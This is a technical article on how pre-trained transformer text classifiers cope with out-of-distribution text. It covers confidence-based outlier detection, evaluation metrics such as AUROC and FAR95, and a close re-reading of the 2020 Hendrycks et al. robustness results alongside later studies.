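# Pre-trained transformers on out-of-distribution text: accuracy, outlier detection and negative confidence as a score

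## Unfamiliar text and confidence as an outlier score

In natural language processing, out-of-distribution robustness is a text classifier's ability to handle text unlike its training text. A text classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as favourable or unfavourable for a film review, or one of twenty subjects for a newsgroup post. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled and usually test it on further examples from the same collection. In use, it also receives text that differs in style or topic, or that has nothing to do with the task.

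An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source as the classifier's labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source. What the classifier should do with an OOD input depends on whether its labels still fit. Suppose a developer has trained a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A restaurant review that complains about cold soup and a rude waiter is OOD, but it is still unfavourable, and the classifier should label it that way. A newsgroup post on how to adjust a motorcycle's carburettor is also OOD, but neither label fits it, so the system should abstain or pass the post to a person.

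Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, divide robustness this way. OOD generalisation means keeping accuracy on OOD text to which the same labels still apply. OOD detection means telling OOD inputs from ID inputs, so that the system can abstain or fall back on something more cautious. The two aims can conflict, because a detector that flags everything from a new source will also flag the restaurant review. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, avoid this conflict by counting an input as OOD for detection only if its true label is missing from the classifier's list. Under this definition, the restaurant review is not an outlier, and the classifier may accept it.

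### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Most of the classifiers discussed here are transformers, neural networks that represent each word of a text as a list of numbers and recompute each list several times using the lists of the surrounding words. Their training has two stages. In pre-training, the network processes a large body of unlabelled text on a task where the answers come from the text itself. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, learned mainly by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa, which Facebook researchers published in 2019, has much the same design but was pre-trained on more text. In fine-tuning, a developer adds a small output layer with one output per label and trains the network further on labelled examples of the task, here the film reviews.

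Pre-training and fine-tuning use different text, and "in-distribution" could refer to either. BERT's pre-training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles on motorcycles, so the carburettor post may resemble something in it. The post still counts as OOD because, by convention, "in-distribution" and "OOD" refer to the task's labelled data unless a writer specifies the pre-training data.

### From logits to a decision

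For each input the output layer produces one number per label, called a logit. A higher logit means stronger support for that label, but logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. If x is the input, y a label and z_y that label's logit, then

p(y | x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all labels k. Suppose a film review gets the logits 3 for "favourable" and −1 for "unfavourable". The exponentials are about 20.09 and 0.37, so "favourable" receives 20.09 / 20.46, or 0.98. Suppose the carburettor post gets 0.6 and 0.2. The exponentials are 1.82 and 1.22, and "favourable" again comes out on top, this time with only 0.60.

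The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, and that highest probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or simply the confidence. The outlier score is its negative:

score(x) = −max_y p(y | x).

Because of the minus sign, a high score means the input is probably an outlier. The film review scores −0.98 and the post scores higher, at −0.60. The developer then picks a threshold. With a threshold of −0.70, the system flags every input that scores above −0.70, meaning those with a confidence below 0.70, and answers the others. It would answer the film review and flag the post.

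Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017). Some researchers, such as Zhou and colleagues, use 1 minus the highest probability instead, which adds 1 to every score without changing the order of the inputs. Both versions use a probability that the softmax already produces, so they need no outliers for training and no change to the classifier. With C labels, the confidence can't fall below 1/C, or 0.5 for two labels, so a classifier with fewer labels has less room for its confidence to drop when it is uncertain.

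### Measuring a detector

A detector is a second classifier that labels each input as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). Accuracy is a poor measure of how well it works. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that when one class is much more common, a detector can achieve high accuracy by always guessing that class. Researchers therefore measure how well the detector's scores separate the two groups.

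Suppose a classifier processes eight inputs. The four ID inputs get the confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.85, and the four OOD inputs get 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60. The groups overlap, since one outlier has a higher confidence than two of the ID inputs. Each possible threshold strikes a different bargain:

| Flag every confidence up to | OOD inputs caught | ID inputs falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
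| 0.60 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.85 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.97 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.99 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of outliers caught against the share of ID inputs falsely flagged as the threshold moves down the table. Here the curve's height is 3/4 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area is 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875. The AUROC is also the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input. Four OOD inputs and four ID inputs make 16 pairs. The outliers at 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60 each have a lower confidence than all four ID inputs, which gives 12 pairs in the right order. The outlier at 0.95 has a lower confidence than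 only two of them, which gives 2 more, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A value under 50% means that the classifier tends to be more confident on outliers than on ID inputs.

The AUROC averages over every threshold, but a working system has to use one. Two other measures each fix an operating point. FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR95, in papers that treat ID as the positive class, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With four inputs on each side, reaching 95% requires all four. To catch every outlier, the detector must flag every input with a confidence of 0.95 or less, which includes the ID inputs at 0.90 and 0.85, so FAR95 is 50%. To accept every ID input,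 it must accept every input with a confidence of 0.85 or more, which includes the outlier at 0.95, so FPR95 is 25%.

The two rates are sensitive to different mistakes. FAR95 depends heavily on the few outliers with the highest confidence. Without the outlier at 0.95, the false alarms in the example would drop from half to none. FPR95 depends on the ID inputs with the lowest confidence. If the film review at 0.85 had scored 0.62 instead, accepting every ID input would let through three of the four outliers, while catching every outlier would still flag half the ID inputs.

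Guessing gives 95% on FAR95, compared with 50% on AUROC. If a detector ignores the text and assigns every input a random score, ID and OOD inputs have the same distribution of scores. A threshold low enough to flag 95% of the OOD inputs therefore flags 95% of the ID inputs too. The same argument holds with ID and OOD swapped, so guessing also gives 95% on FPR95. Lower is better on both metrics, so a FAR95 of 80% is better than chance, but few people would want to run a system that rejects four-fifths of its legitimate inputs.

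None of the three measures accounts for how common outliers are. If the eight inputs are typical and half of all incoming text is OOD, the threshold that catches every outlier flags six of every eight inputs, and four of those six flags are right. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, the same threshold flags that one and about 50 ordinary inputs, so roughly one flag in fifty is right. For this reason, some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of flags that are right and recall is the share of outliers caught.

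### One label for two error rates

Fixed-threshold measures with the same name can mean different things in different papers, because researchers differ on which class they treat as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, so their "FPR95" is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues call the same quantity FAR95 in their 2020 benchmark of text classifiers, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) follows them. Zhou and colleagues also report a "FAR95", but they treat ID as positive, so theirs is the share of outliers that pass as ID. For the eight inputs above, FAR95 would be 50% by the 2020 benchmark's definition and 25% by Zhou's.

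*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) takes ID as positive, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines its false positive rate in the same way. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies which cite one another switch between the two calculations without explicit clarification, and the only remedy it proposes is separate subscripts. The choice of positive class does not affect the AUROC, provided the sign of the score is reversed too, because every pair then stays in the same order.

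The choice of convention also affects what data a developer needs to set the threshold. A developer can set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs before deployment, using only ID data such as spare film reviews. Setting one that catches 95% of outliers requires a collection of outliers, and the threshold changes with the collection. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object to benchmarks in which the threshold varies from one OOD test set to the next, because a deployed system has a single threshold and nobody can fit it to future outliers. They recommend tuning the threshold on ID data, or on a separate set of outliers not used in the final test, and then keeping it fixed.

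They also criticize the AUROC for measuring whether the two groups' scores overlap but not how far apart they are. If every ID input had a confidence of 0.99 and every outlier 0.98, the AUROC would be 100%, yet a threshold set 0.01 too low would miss every outlier. An AUROC is best read as what some threshold could achieve.

### Why the order can be useful when the value is not

The classifier has no chance of labelling the carburettor post correctly, because neither label is right, but its confidence can still be 0.60. Softmax outputs must sum to 1 over the available labels, which don't include "neither". For such a post, a confidence of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right.

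Confidence can mislead even when one of the labels fits. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this partly to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small increases in a logit into large changes in probability. With two labels, gaps of 2, 4 and 6 between the logits give confidences of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. A classifier whose gaps between logits are slightly large will assign near-certain confidence to most inputs, regardless of its accuracy.

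Detection requires only that the confidences rank the inputs well, since the AUROC, FAR95 and FPR95 all depend only on the order of the inputs. Suppose the eight inputs went to a two-label classifier, and something in its training had doubled every gap between its logits. The outliers' confidences would rise from 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60 to about 0.997, 0.94, 0.78 and 0.69, and those of the ID inputs would all rise to 0.97 or more. The new values might be far worse as probabilities, but the order would be the same, and so would the AUROC of 87.5% and both error rates. The developer would only have to move the threshold. Salehi and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a method that divides all logits by a large constant before the softmax, so that every probability is close to 1/N, where N is the number of labels. These values may mean nothing as confidences, but the small differences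 that remain can still separate ID from OOD inputs.

The score needs ID inputs to usually get wider gaps between their logits than outliers do. Plausibly they will, because fine-tuning on film reviews widens the gap for inputs with features that went with one label in those reviews, such as the words "masterpiece" and "tedious". A post about carburettors has few such features, so its logits may well stay close together. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because the training data contain no outliers and training therefore never penalises a wide gap on one. For example, the post "Terrible weather on Sunday, so the ride moves to the 14th" contains the word "terrible", which strongly favours the label "unfavourable", so it could easily be the outlier with a confidence of 0.95.

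The restaurant review poses the reverse problem. It uses many of the same words of praise and blame as film reviews, which should keep the confidence high. But its subject and style are unfamiliar, and if these lower the confidence far enough, the system will flag a review that it would have labelled correctly. How well confidence works as an outlier score therefore depends largely on whether the new text differs in the features that determine the label (semantic shift) or in other features such as genre and length (background shift).

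## The 2020 test of accuracy on shifted text

By 2020, large pre-trained transformers came close to human performance on many language tasks, but researchers mostly tested them on text from the same source as their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested OOD generalisation, which is how well a model performs on text from a different source. They had some reason to expect lower accuracy, because earlier work had found that transformers can rely heavily on accidental patterns in a dataset, such as a word that annotators used more often with one label. Text from another source is less likely to contain the same patterns.

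### Datasets and models

A test of this kind needs two bodies of text that share a task but differ in origin. Hendrycks and colleagues either split a dataset by its metadata, such as the type of restaurant under review, or paired two datasets that have the same task. They used seven datasets in all:

| Dataset | Task | Sources of text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Is a film review favourable or unfavourable? | Short reviews by experts (SST-2), full-length reviews by the public (IMDb) | Accuracy |
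| Yelp | Is a restaurant review favourable or unfavourable? | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | Accuracy |
| Amazon | How many stars, from 1 to 5, did the reviewer give? | Five categories of clothing, plus music and films | Accuracy |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Captions (Images, MSRvid) and news (Headlines, MSRpar) | Pearson correlation |
| ReCoRD | What is the answer to a question about a news article? | CNN and the Daily Mail | Exact match |
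| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Telephone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters | Accuracy |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely a model's similarity scores follow people's ratings. Here it is multiplied by 100, so 100 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Exact match is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer.

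The simplest of the thirteen models is a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Six others start from word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that word2vec or GloVe computes from a large body of unlabelled text. An encoder then combines the lists for a whole text, using a plain average, an LSTM (which processes the words in order and updates a running summary) or a convolutional network (ConvNet, which scans short runs of neighbouring words). For ReCoRD, the only non-transformer model is Document QA, a reading-comprehension system that uses GloVe. The transformers are BERT Base, BERT Large, the large version of RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT).

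Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes call the older models "models without pretraining", although the word2vec and GloVe embeddings in these models are learned from unlabelled text. The encoder above the embeddings is trained from scratch on the labelled data, whereas all the layers of a transformer are pre-trained before fine-tuning.

The team trained each model on text from only one source, tuned its settings on more text from that source, and then tested it on that source and a new one. In domain adaptation, by contrast, a developer uses text from the new source to adjust the model.

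### How far the scores fell

The generalisation gap is a model's score on ID test data minus its score on OOD test data. The table below gives both scores for five of the models on four shifts, with the change in brackets. Some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the listed scores because of rounding.

| Trained on → also tested on | LSTM, word2vec | ConvNet, GloVe | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
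|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images → MSRvid | 75.7, 38.3 (−37.4) | 81.8, 57.8 (−24.1) | 91.8, 89.5 (−2.3) | 92.8, 90.5 (−2.3) | 94.2, 94.3 (+0.1) |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 66.2, −1.9 (−68.1) | 69.6, 10.9 (−58.7) | 87.0, 69.9 (−17.1) | 88.3, 63.6 (−24.7) | 91.3, 75.5 (−15.8) |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5, 78.0 (−9.5) | 84.8, 81.0 (−3.8) | 91.9, 87.5 (−4.4) | 93.6, 88.3 (−5.3) | 95.6, 92.8 (−2.8) |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9, 63.7 (−26.3) | 91.0, 80.0 (−10.9) | 91.8, 87.6 (−4.3) | 92.9, 88.6 (−4.3) | 94.3, 91.0 (−3.4) |

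The differences are largest on STS-B. Images and MSRvid both consist of captions, but the word2vec LSTM lost half its correlation between them and RoBERTa lost none. Between the two news sources, the same LSTM lost all of its correlation, and even the transformers lost 16 to 25 points. Pre-training may not account for the whole difference, because the models also compare sentences differently. The older models encode each sentence separately and measure the angle between the two encodings. The team followed standard BERT fine-tuning, which puts both sentences into one input so the network can relate the words of one to the words of the other.

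The shift from IMDb to SST-2 gives a cleaner comparison because several models start from almost the same accuracy. On IMDb, both ConvNets reach 91.0% and BERT Base reaches 91.8%. On SST-2, the word2vec ConvNet falls to 83.0% and the GloVe ConvNet to 80.0%, while BERT Base falls only to 87.6%. Testing on IMDb alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another.

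On MNLI, BERT Base trained on telephone calls scores 81.4% on further calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, and none of the four transformers in the table drops by as much as 2 points. On the Amazon data, BERT Base keeps its accuracy between closely related categories, such as men's and women's clothing, but does badly when trained on baby clothing and tested on music. Neither set of results shows how transformers compare with older models, because the MNLI table lists only transformers and the Amazon results cover only BERT Base.

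Hendrycks and colleagues write that pre-trained transformers are "typically the most robust" on Yelp, but whether this is true depends on the measure. Averaged over the twelve shifts between types of restaurant, accuracy falls by 0.8 points for BERT Base and 0.9 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.7 for the GloVe ConvNet and 0.8 for the word2vec LSTM. The transformers' accuracy therefore falls no less than that of these two models. They do have higher accuracy on the new restaurants, averaging 90.5% for BERT Base and 92.2% for RoBERTa, compared with 89.4% for the GloVe ConvNet. Small differences in this table may not be reliable. Nearly all its figures are multiples of 0.2, which would fit test sets of 500 reviews, and at that size an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

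The paper's abstract describes the transformers' declines as "substantially smaller" than those of previous models, while the results section describes their gaps as "often" smaller. The tables support "often", since the transformers' declines are nearly always much smaller on STS-B, but from SST-2 to IMDb the GloVe ConvNet loses 3.8 points and BERT Base 4.4. The finding also concerns only changes in the source of the text. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) flipped 30% of the training labels on SST-2 and IMDb, and average accuracy fell by 14 points for the transformers and 3 for the LSTMs.

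### Small gaps and high accuracy

A model can have a small gap because it had little accuracy to lose. From Headlines to MSRpar, the bag of words' correlation falls from 26.8 to 10.1, and BERT Base's falls from 87.0 to 69.9. The bag of words has a slightly smaller gap, 16.7 points compared with 17.1, but BERT Base is still the much better choice for scoring similarity on MSRpar.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary classifiers. One falls from 80% accuracy on ID data to 75% on OOD data, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop, but the second is more accurate on both kinds of data. The paper proposes using two measures together. Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. Relative robustness is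 the change in OOD accuracy produced by an intervention, such as a different training method. A useful intervention should improve both, because a method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both ID and OOD data.

By this reasoning, the IMDb-to-SST-2 result is good evidence that BERT is more robust. BERT's ID accuracy is only 0.8 points higher than the two ConvNets', but its OOD accuracy is 4.6 and 7.6 points higher. On Yelp, BERT Base leads the GloVe ConvNet by 1.1 points on familiar restaurants and 1.0 on new ones, so it is just a slightly better classifier on both.

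Another weakness of the gap is that the two test sets may not be equally hard. After training on the Daily Mail, Document QA correctly answers 30.8% of Daily Mail questions and 36.9% of CNN questions. The CNN questions are probably easier for it, since it is unlikely to have learned more about CNN than about its own training source. Hendrycks and colleagues also attribute the pattern to a difference in difficulty.

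Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate difficulty from transfer. They call the usual gap the source drop and add a target drop, which keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. The target drop is the score of a model trained on the new source minus the score of the model that comes from elsewhere, both on the new source's test set. The two are related by

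source drop = target drop + (ID score on the old source − ID score on the new source).

The last term measures how much harder the new source is for a model trained on it. For Document QA moving from CNN to the Daily Mail, the source drop is 9.3 points. The difference in difficulty accounts for 39.0 − 30.8 = 8.2 of them, and the target drop for only 1.1. The ReCoRD scores are easier to interpret when sorted by test set:

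| Test set | Training data | Document QA | DistilBERT | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | Daily Mail | 30.8 | 36.7 | 48.2 | 61.2 | 73.0 |
| Daily Mail | CNN | 29.7 | 34.8 | 46.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 |
| CNN | CNN | 39.0 | 45.0 | 53.2 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| CNN | Daily Mail | 36.9 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 65.5 | 73.0 |

On either test set, changing the training source lowers a model's score by about 2 points at most, and RoBERTa does better on CNN when trained on the Daily Mail than when trained on CNN. Most of the noticeable drop in accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues report for ReCoRD comes from the Daily Mail questions being harder. The models do differ in the share of questions they answer correctly, which ranges from about 30% for Document QA to over 70% for RoBERTa.

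The same calculation reverses the ranking for models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, where the GloVe ConvNet seemed to hold up better than BERT Base. On IMDb reviews, the ConvNet scores 91.0% after training on IMDb and 81.0% after training on SST-2, a target drop of 10.0 points. BERT Base scores 91.8% and 87.5%, a target drop of 4.3 points. The gap between the ConvNet's SST-2 and IMDb scores was small because its SST-2 score was low to begin with.

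In the other direction, the target drop is less favourable to BERT. On SST-2 reviews, BERT Base scores 91.9% after training on SST-2 and 87.6% after training on IMDb, again 4.3 points less. The word2vec ConvNet loses 2.3 points, from 85.3% to 83.0%, and the bag of words also loses 2.3. Even when trained on IMDb, BERT is still more accurate on SST-2 than either of these models trained on SST-2. A target drop also depends on how much labelled text each source provides. Calderon and colleagues gave every source within a task the same amount in their benchmark, but the 2020 test was not designed to control for this.

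### Model size

Hendrycks and colleagues report that larger models do not have smaller accuracy gaps on text, although they tend to in image classification. Their evidence is a chart of the drop in accuracy from SST-2 to IMDb for two sizes of BERT and four of ALBERT. BERT Large, for example, loses 5.3 points, while BERT Base loses 4.4.

The full tables give scores for both sizes of BERT on 22 shifts. BERT Large has the larger gap on 13 of them, the smaller gap on 6 and the same gap on 3, which supports the claim. But it also has the higher OOD score on 15 of the 22. Its advantage is large on ReCoRD, where it scores 59.8% on the Daily Mail after training on CNN, against 46.7% for BERT Base. The larger model usually improves accuracy on both familiar and new text, but gains at least as much on familiar text, so the gap stays the same or widens. For a developer choosing between the two models,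 accuracy on new text matters more than the gap.

One exception is the shift from Headlines to MSRpar, where BERT Large scores 63.6 and BERT Base 69.9, although the larger model was better on Headlines. On Yelp, BERT Large has the higher OOD accuracy on only 7 of 12 shifts, and most of those differences could be due to chance with a test set of 500 reviews. The claim is also based on only two sizes of one model and a single shift for ALBERT. Calderon and colleagues later found smaller drops in larger fine-tuned models.

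### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used distillation during pre-training to make a model 40% smaller than BERT that kept 97% of its performance on language-understanding tests. Those tests mostly used in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that distillation can reduce robustness, and warn that developers who test compressed models only on in-distribution text may miss this.

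As evidence for this, they cite the shift from CNN to the Daily Mail, where DistilBERT loses 10.2 points and BERT Base loses 6.6. However, the Daily Mail questions are harder for both models, and more so for DistilBERT. On the Daily Mail test set, training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail lowers DistilBERT's score by 1.9 points and BERT Base's by 1.5. On the CNN test set, training on the Daily Mail instead of CNN lowers them by 1.1 and 1.4. The ReCoRD results therefore show that DistilBERT is much worse than BERT Base at answering questions about news articles, but they show almost nothing about how well it transfers.

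In the other tables, "can reduce robustness" is a fair description of the MNLI results but a poor one of the Yelp results. On MNLI, DistilBERT is 3.9 points behind BERT Base on telephone calls, 4.8 behind on face-to-face conversations and 6.7 behind on letters, which is some evidence of a loss beyond its generally lower accuracy. On Yelp, DistilBERT has higher OOD accuracy than BERT Base on 10 of 12 shifts and ties on one.

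Even a consistent deficit for DistilBERT would not show that distillation caused it. *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) notes that DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT and that its developers also dropped one of BERT's two pre-training tasks. Separating these effects would require a network of DistilBERT's size given ordinary pre-training on the same text, which the 2020 test did not include.

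### More and more varied pre-training text

Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on larger and more diverse data can improve robustness, because RoBERTa does better than BERT Large. This is the most consistent difference between transformers in the paper. RoBERTa has the higher OOD score on all 22 shifts in the tables, and its gap is smaller on all four STS-B shifts and in both directions between SST-2 and IMDb.

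The cause is harder to identify. RoBERTa was pre-trained on 160 gigabytes of text, more than ten times as much as BERT, according to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024). But its developers also removed BERT's next-sentence task, which required deciding whether one passage follows another, and used much larger batches and higher learning rates, according to Facebook AI's *RoBERTa* announcement. A Stanford course handout adds that the words hidden from BERT stayed the same throughout pre-training, while those hidden from RoBERTa changed, and that the two models split words into pieces differently.

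These changes may have mattered a good deal. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) replicated BERT's pre-training and found that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They also warned that settings such as these significantly affect results, which makes it hard to compare models from different developers. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT Large could come from more text, more varied text, longer or better training, or a combination. Hendrycks and colleagues word their inference cautiously in the results section, calling the extra data "one of the largest differences" between the models, but in the introduction they present the inference as something they demonstrate.

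The Stanford handout lists CC-News, a collection of news articles, among RoBERTa's sources, but only books and Wikipedia among BERT's. ReCoRD and two of the four STS-B sources also consist of news, so RoBERTa may do well there because its pre-training text resembled the new source. If so, more varied pre-training text would help mainly by making such a resemblance more likely. The 2020 test can't distinguish this from a general benefit of varied text, because it defines OOD by the labelled data alone.

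*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests the quantity of training data separately from its variety for CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. It reports that a larger training set with the same mix of data raises ordinary accuracy but not effective robustness. If text models behave the same way, RoBERTa's extra text would have to help through its variety, but the 2020 paper contains no experiment that could show this.

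### Possible explanations

Hendrycks and colleagues do not settle why pre-trained transformers are more robust. They reject the explanation that the models are simply more accurate, because in their results and in earlier work higher ID accuracy does not reliably come with a smaller gap. The film review results support this, since the word2vec LSTM and the word2vec ConvNet differ by only 1.1 points on IMDb but by 19.3 points on SST-2. On Yelp, however, BERT's small lead is about the same on familiar and new restaurants, so greater accuracy would be enough to explain its lead on the new ones.

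"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" offers the quantity and diversity of pre-training data as partial explanations, though it also gives a reason why quantity isn't enough. BERT's pre-training text contains roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe's contains roughly 840 billion, or 280 times as many, yet the GloVe models usually do worse on new text. Diversity alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because the 840-billion-token version of GloVe was trained on a crawl of the web, which is hardly less varied than books and Wikipedia.

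Their remaining candidate is self-supervised training, which means learning from tasks such as BERT's prediction of hidden words. The supporting evidence comes from image models, where Hendrycks and other co-authors had found that self-supervised tasks improve both OOD accuracy and OOD detection. But GloVe and word2vec also learn from unlabelled text, so self-supervision in general does not distinguish them from BERT either. A narrower explanation fits better, which is that BERT's pre-training also covers how context changes a word's meaning. GloVe gives "cold" the same list of numbers in "cold soup" and "cold case", so the encoder has to learn the effect of context from the labelled reviews alone. Fine-tuning BERT starts from a network that already represents the two uses differently.

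This account is plausible, but the 2020 test can't confirm it because every transformer in it was pre-trained. The older models differ from BERT both in architecture and in how much of the network is pre-trained. Researchers could separate these effects by training the same transformer from random weights on the labelled data and comparing its OOD accuracy with the pre-trained version's.

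## Later tests of accuracy on shifted text

Later studies changed other parts of the 2020 test by controlling the shift more tightly, choosing harder shifts or comparing far more models. Most compared pre-trained transformers with one another, so they are better evidence about which transformers handle new text well than about whether transformers beat older models.

### Changing only the source text

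Besides their text, two datasets for the same task usually differ in who wrote the questions and what instructions the writers followed, and either difference can lower a score. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, removed most of these differences by repeating the procedure behind SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They paid crowdworkers to write questions under nearly the same instructions about four new sets of paragraphs, taken from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then tested more than 100 systems that other researchers had submitted to SQuAD's public ranking on these questions.

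The score is F1, which measures how many words a system's answer shares with a reference answer, up to 100. On the new Wikipedia questions, scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average, so repeating the procedure had changed little. The average drop was 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Harder or more ambiguous questions therefore can't account for most of the systems' drop. The Amazon results for a few systems are:

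| | SQuAD | Amazon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | −3.0 |
| XLNet (transformer) | 95.1 | 81.7 | −13.4 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | −11.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | −16.7 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | −21.0 |

BiDAF is an LSTM-based system from 2016, and one version of it adds word representations from ELMo, a pre-trained LSTM. BERT Large's score drops much less than that of either version, as the 2020 test would suggest, but it also starts much higher. The results for Miller and colleagues' full set of systems show why that matters.

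### Whether a model lies above the line

On a plot with ID score on the horizontal axis and OOD score on the vertical axis, a system whose score does not drop lies on the diagonal. Miller and colleagues found that, for all four new test sets, the systems fall close to a straight line. On Amazon, each extra point on SQuAD goes with about 1.36 extra points, so better systems have smaller gaps, whatever made them better. BERT would have to lie above the line to show that pre-training adds robustness beyond what a higher ID score predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* defines a system's height above the line as its effective robustness.

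A straight line through raw scores can mislead near the top of the scale, where there is less room to improve. Miller and colleagues therefore also used a probit scale, which stretches differences between scores near 0 and 100, and the line fitted the Amazon results better (R² of 0.94, up from 0.89). On that scale, extending the line through the two BiDAF systems to BERT Large's SQuAD score gives an expected Amazon score of 81.5, close to its actual score of 80.8.

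Three systems are weak evidence, and one of the BiDAF systems also has some pre-training. Still, the result is consistent with the 2020 scores on news questions, where changing the training source lowered BERT's score about as much as Document QA's. It differs from the result on film reviews, where BERT did clearly better on SST-2 than ConvNets that had matched it on IMDb. Pre-training may add robustness on some tasks and only improve general performance on others.

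In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to more than 350 transformers, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the ID data and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD data, and fitted the line to models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. Architecture did not affect how far a model was above the line, and size had little effect among the BERT and GPT-2 models. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed for robustness, did not raise models above the line either. Every model in the study was pre-trained, so a model on the line is as robust as other pre-trained models with the same ID score, but the study does not show how it compares with a model without pre-training.

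The exceptions were models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD, which lay well above the line. Some were used zero-shot, receiving only the passage and the question. Others used in-context learning, where the prompt also contains a few solved examples but the model's weights stay the same. A third group was fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer, the way the models had produced text in pre-training. For GPT models, effective robustness fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can over-specialise a model to its task.

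A model above the line isn't necessarily the better choice. The best fully fine-tuned model had about the same OOD score as the best in-context learner, but its SQuAD score was more than 10 points higher. The comparison also treats SQuAD as ID for zero-shot models that never trained on it. Fine-tuning specifically raises a model's SQuAD score, so a zero-shot model can reach the same score only by being better at question answering in general. Its better results on the other 15 datasets are therefore unsurprising.

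### Choosing shifts that are hard

The film review datasets in the 2020 test may be too similar to test robustness well. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier researchers chose datasets mainly for their popularity and so overestimated robustness. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition and question answering, with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each task.

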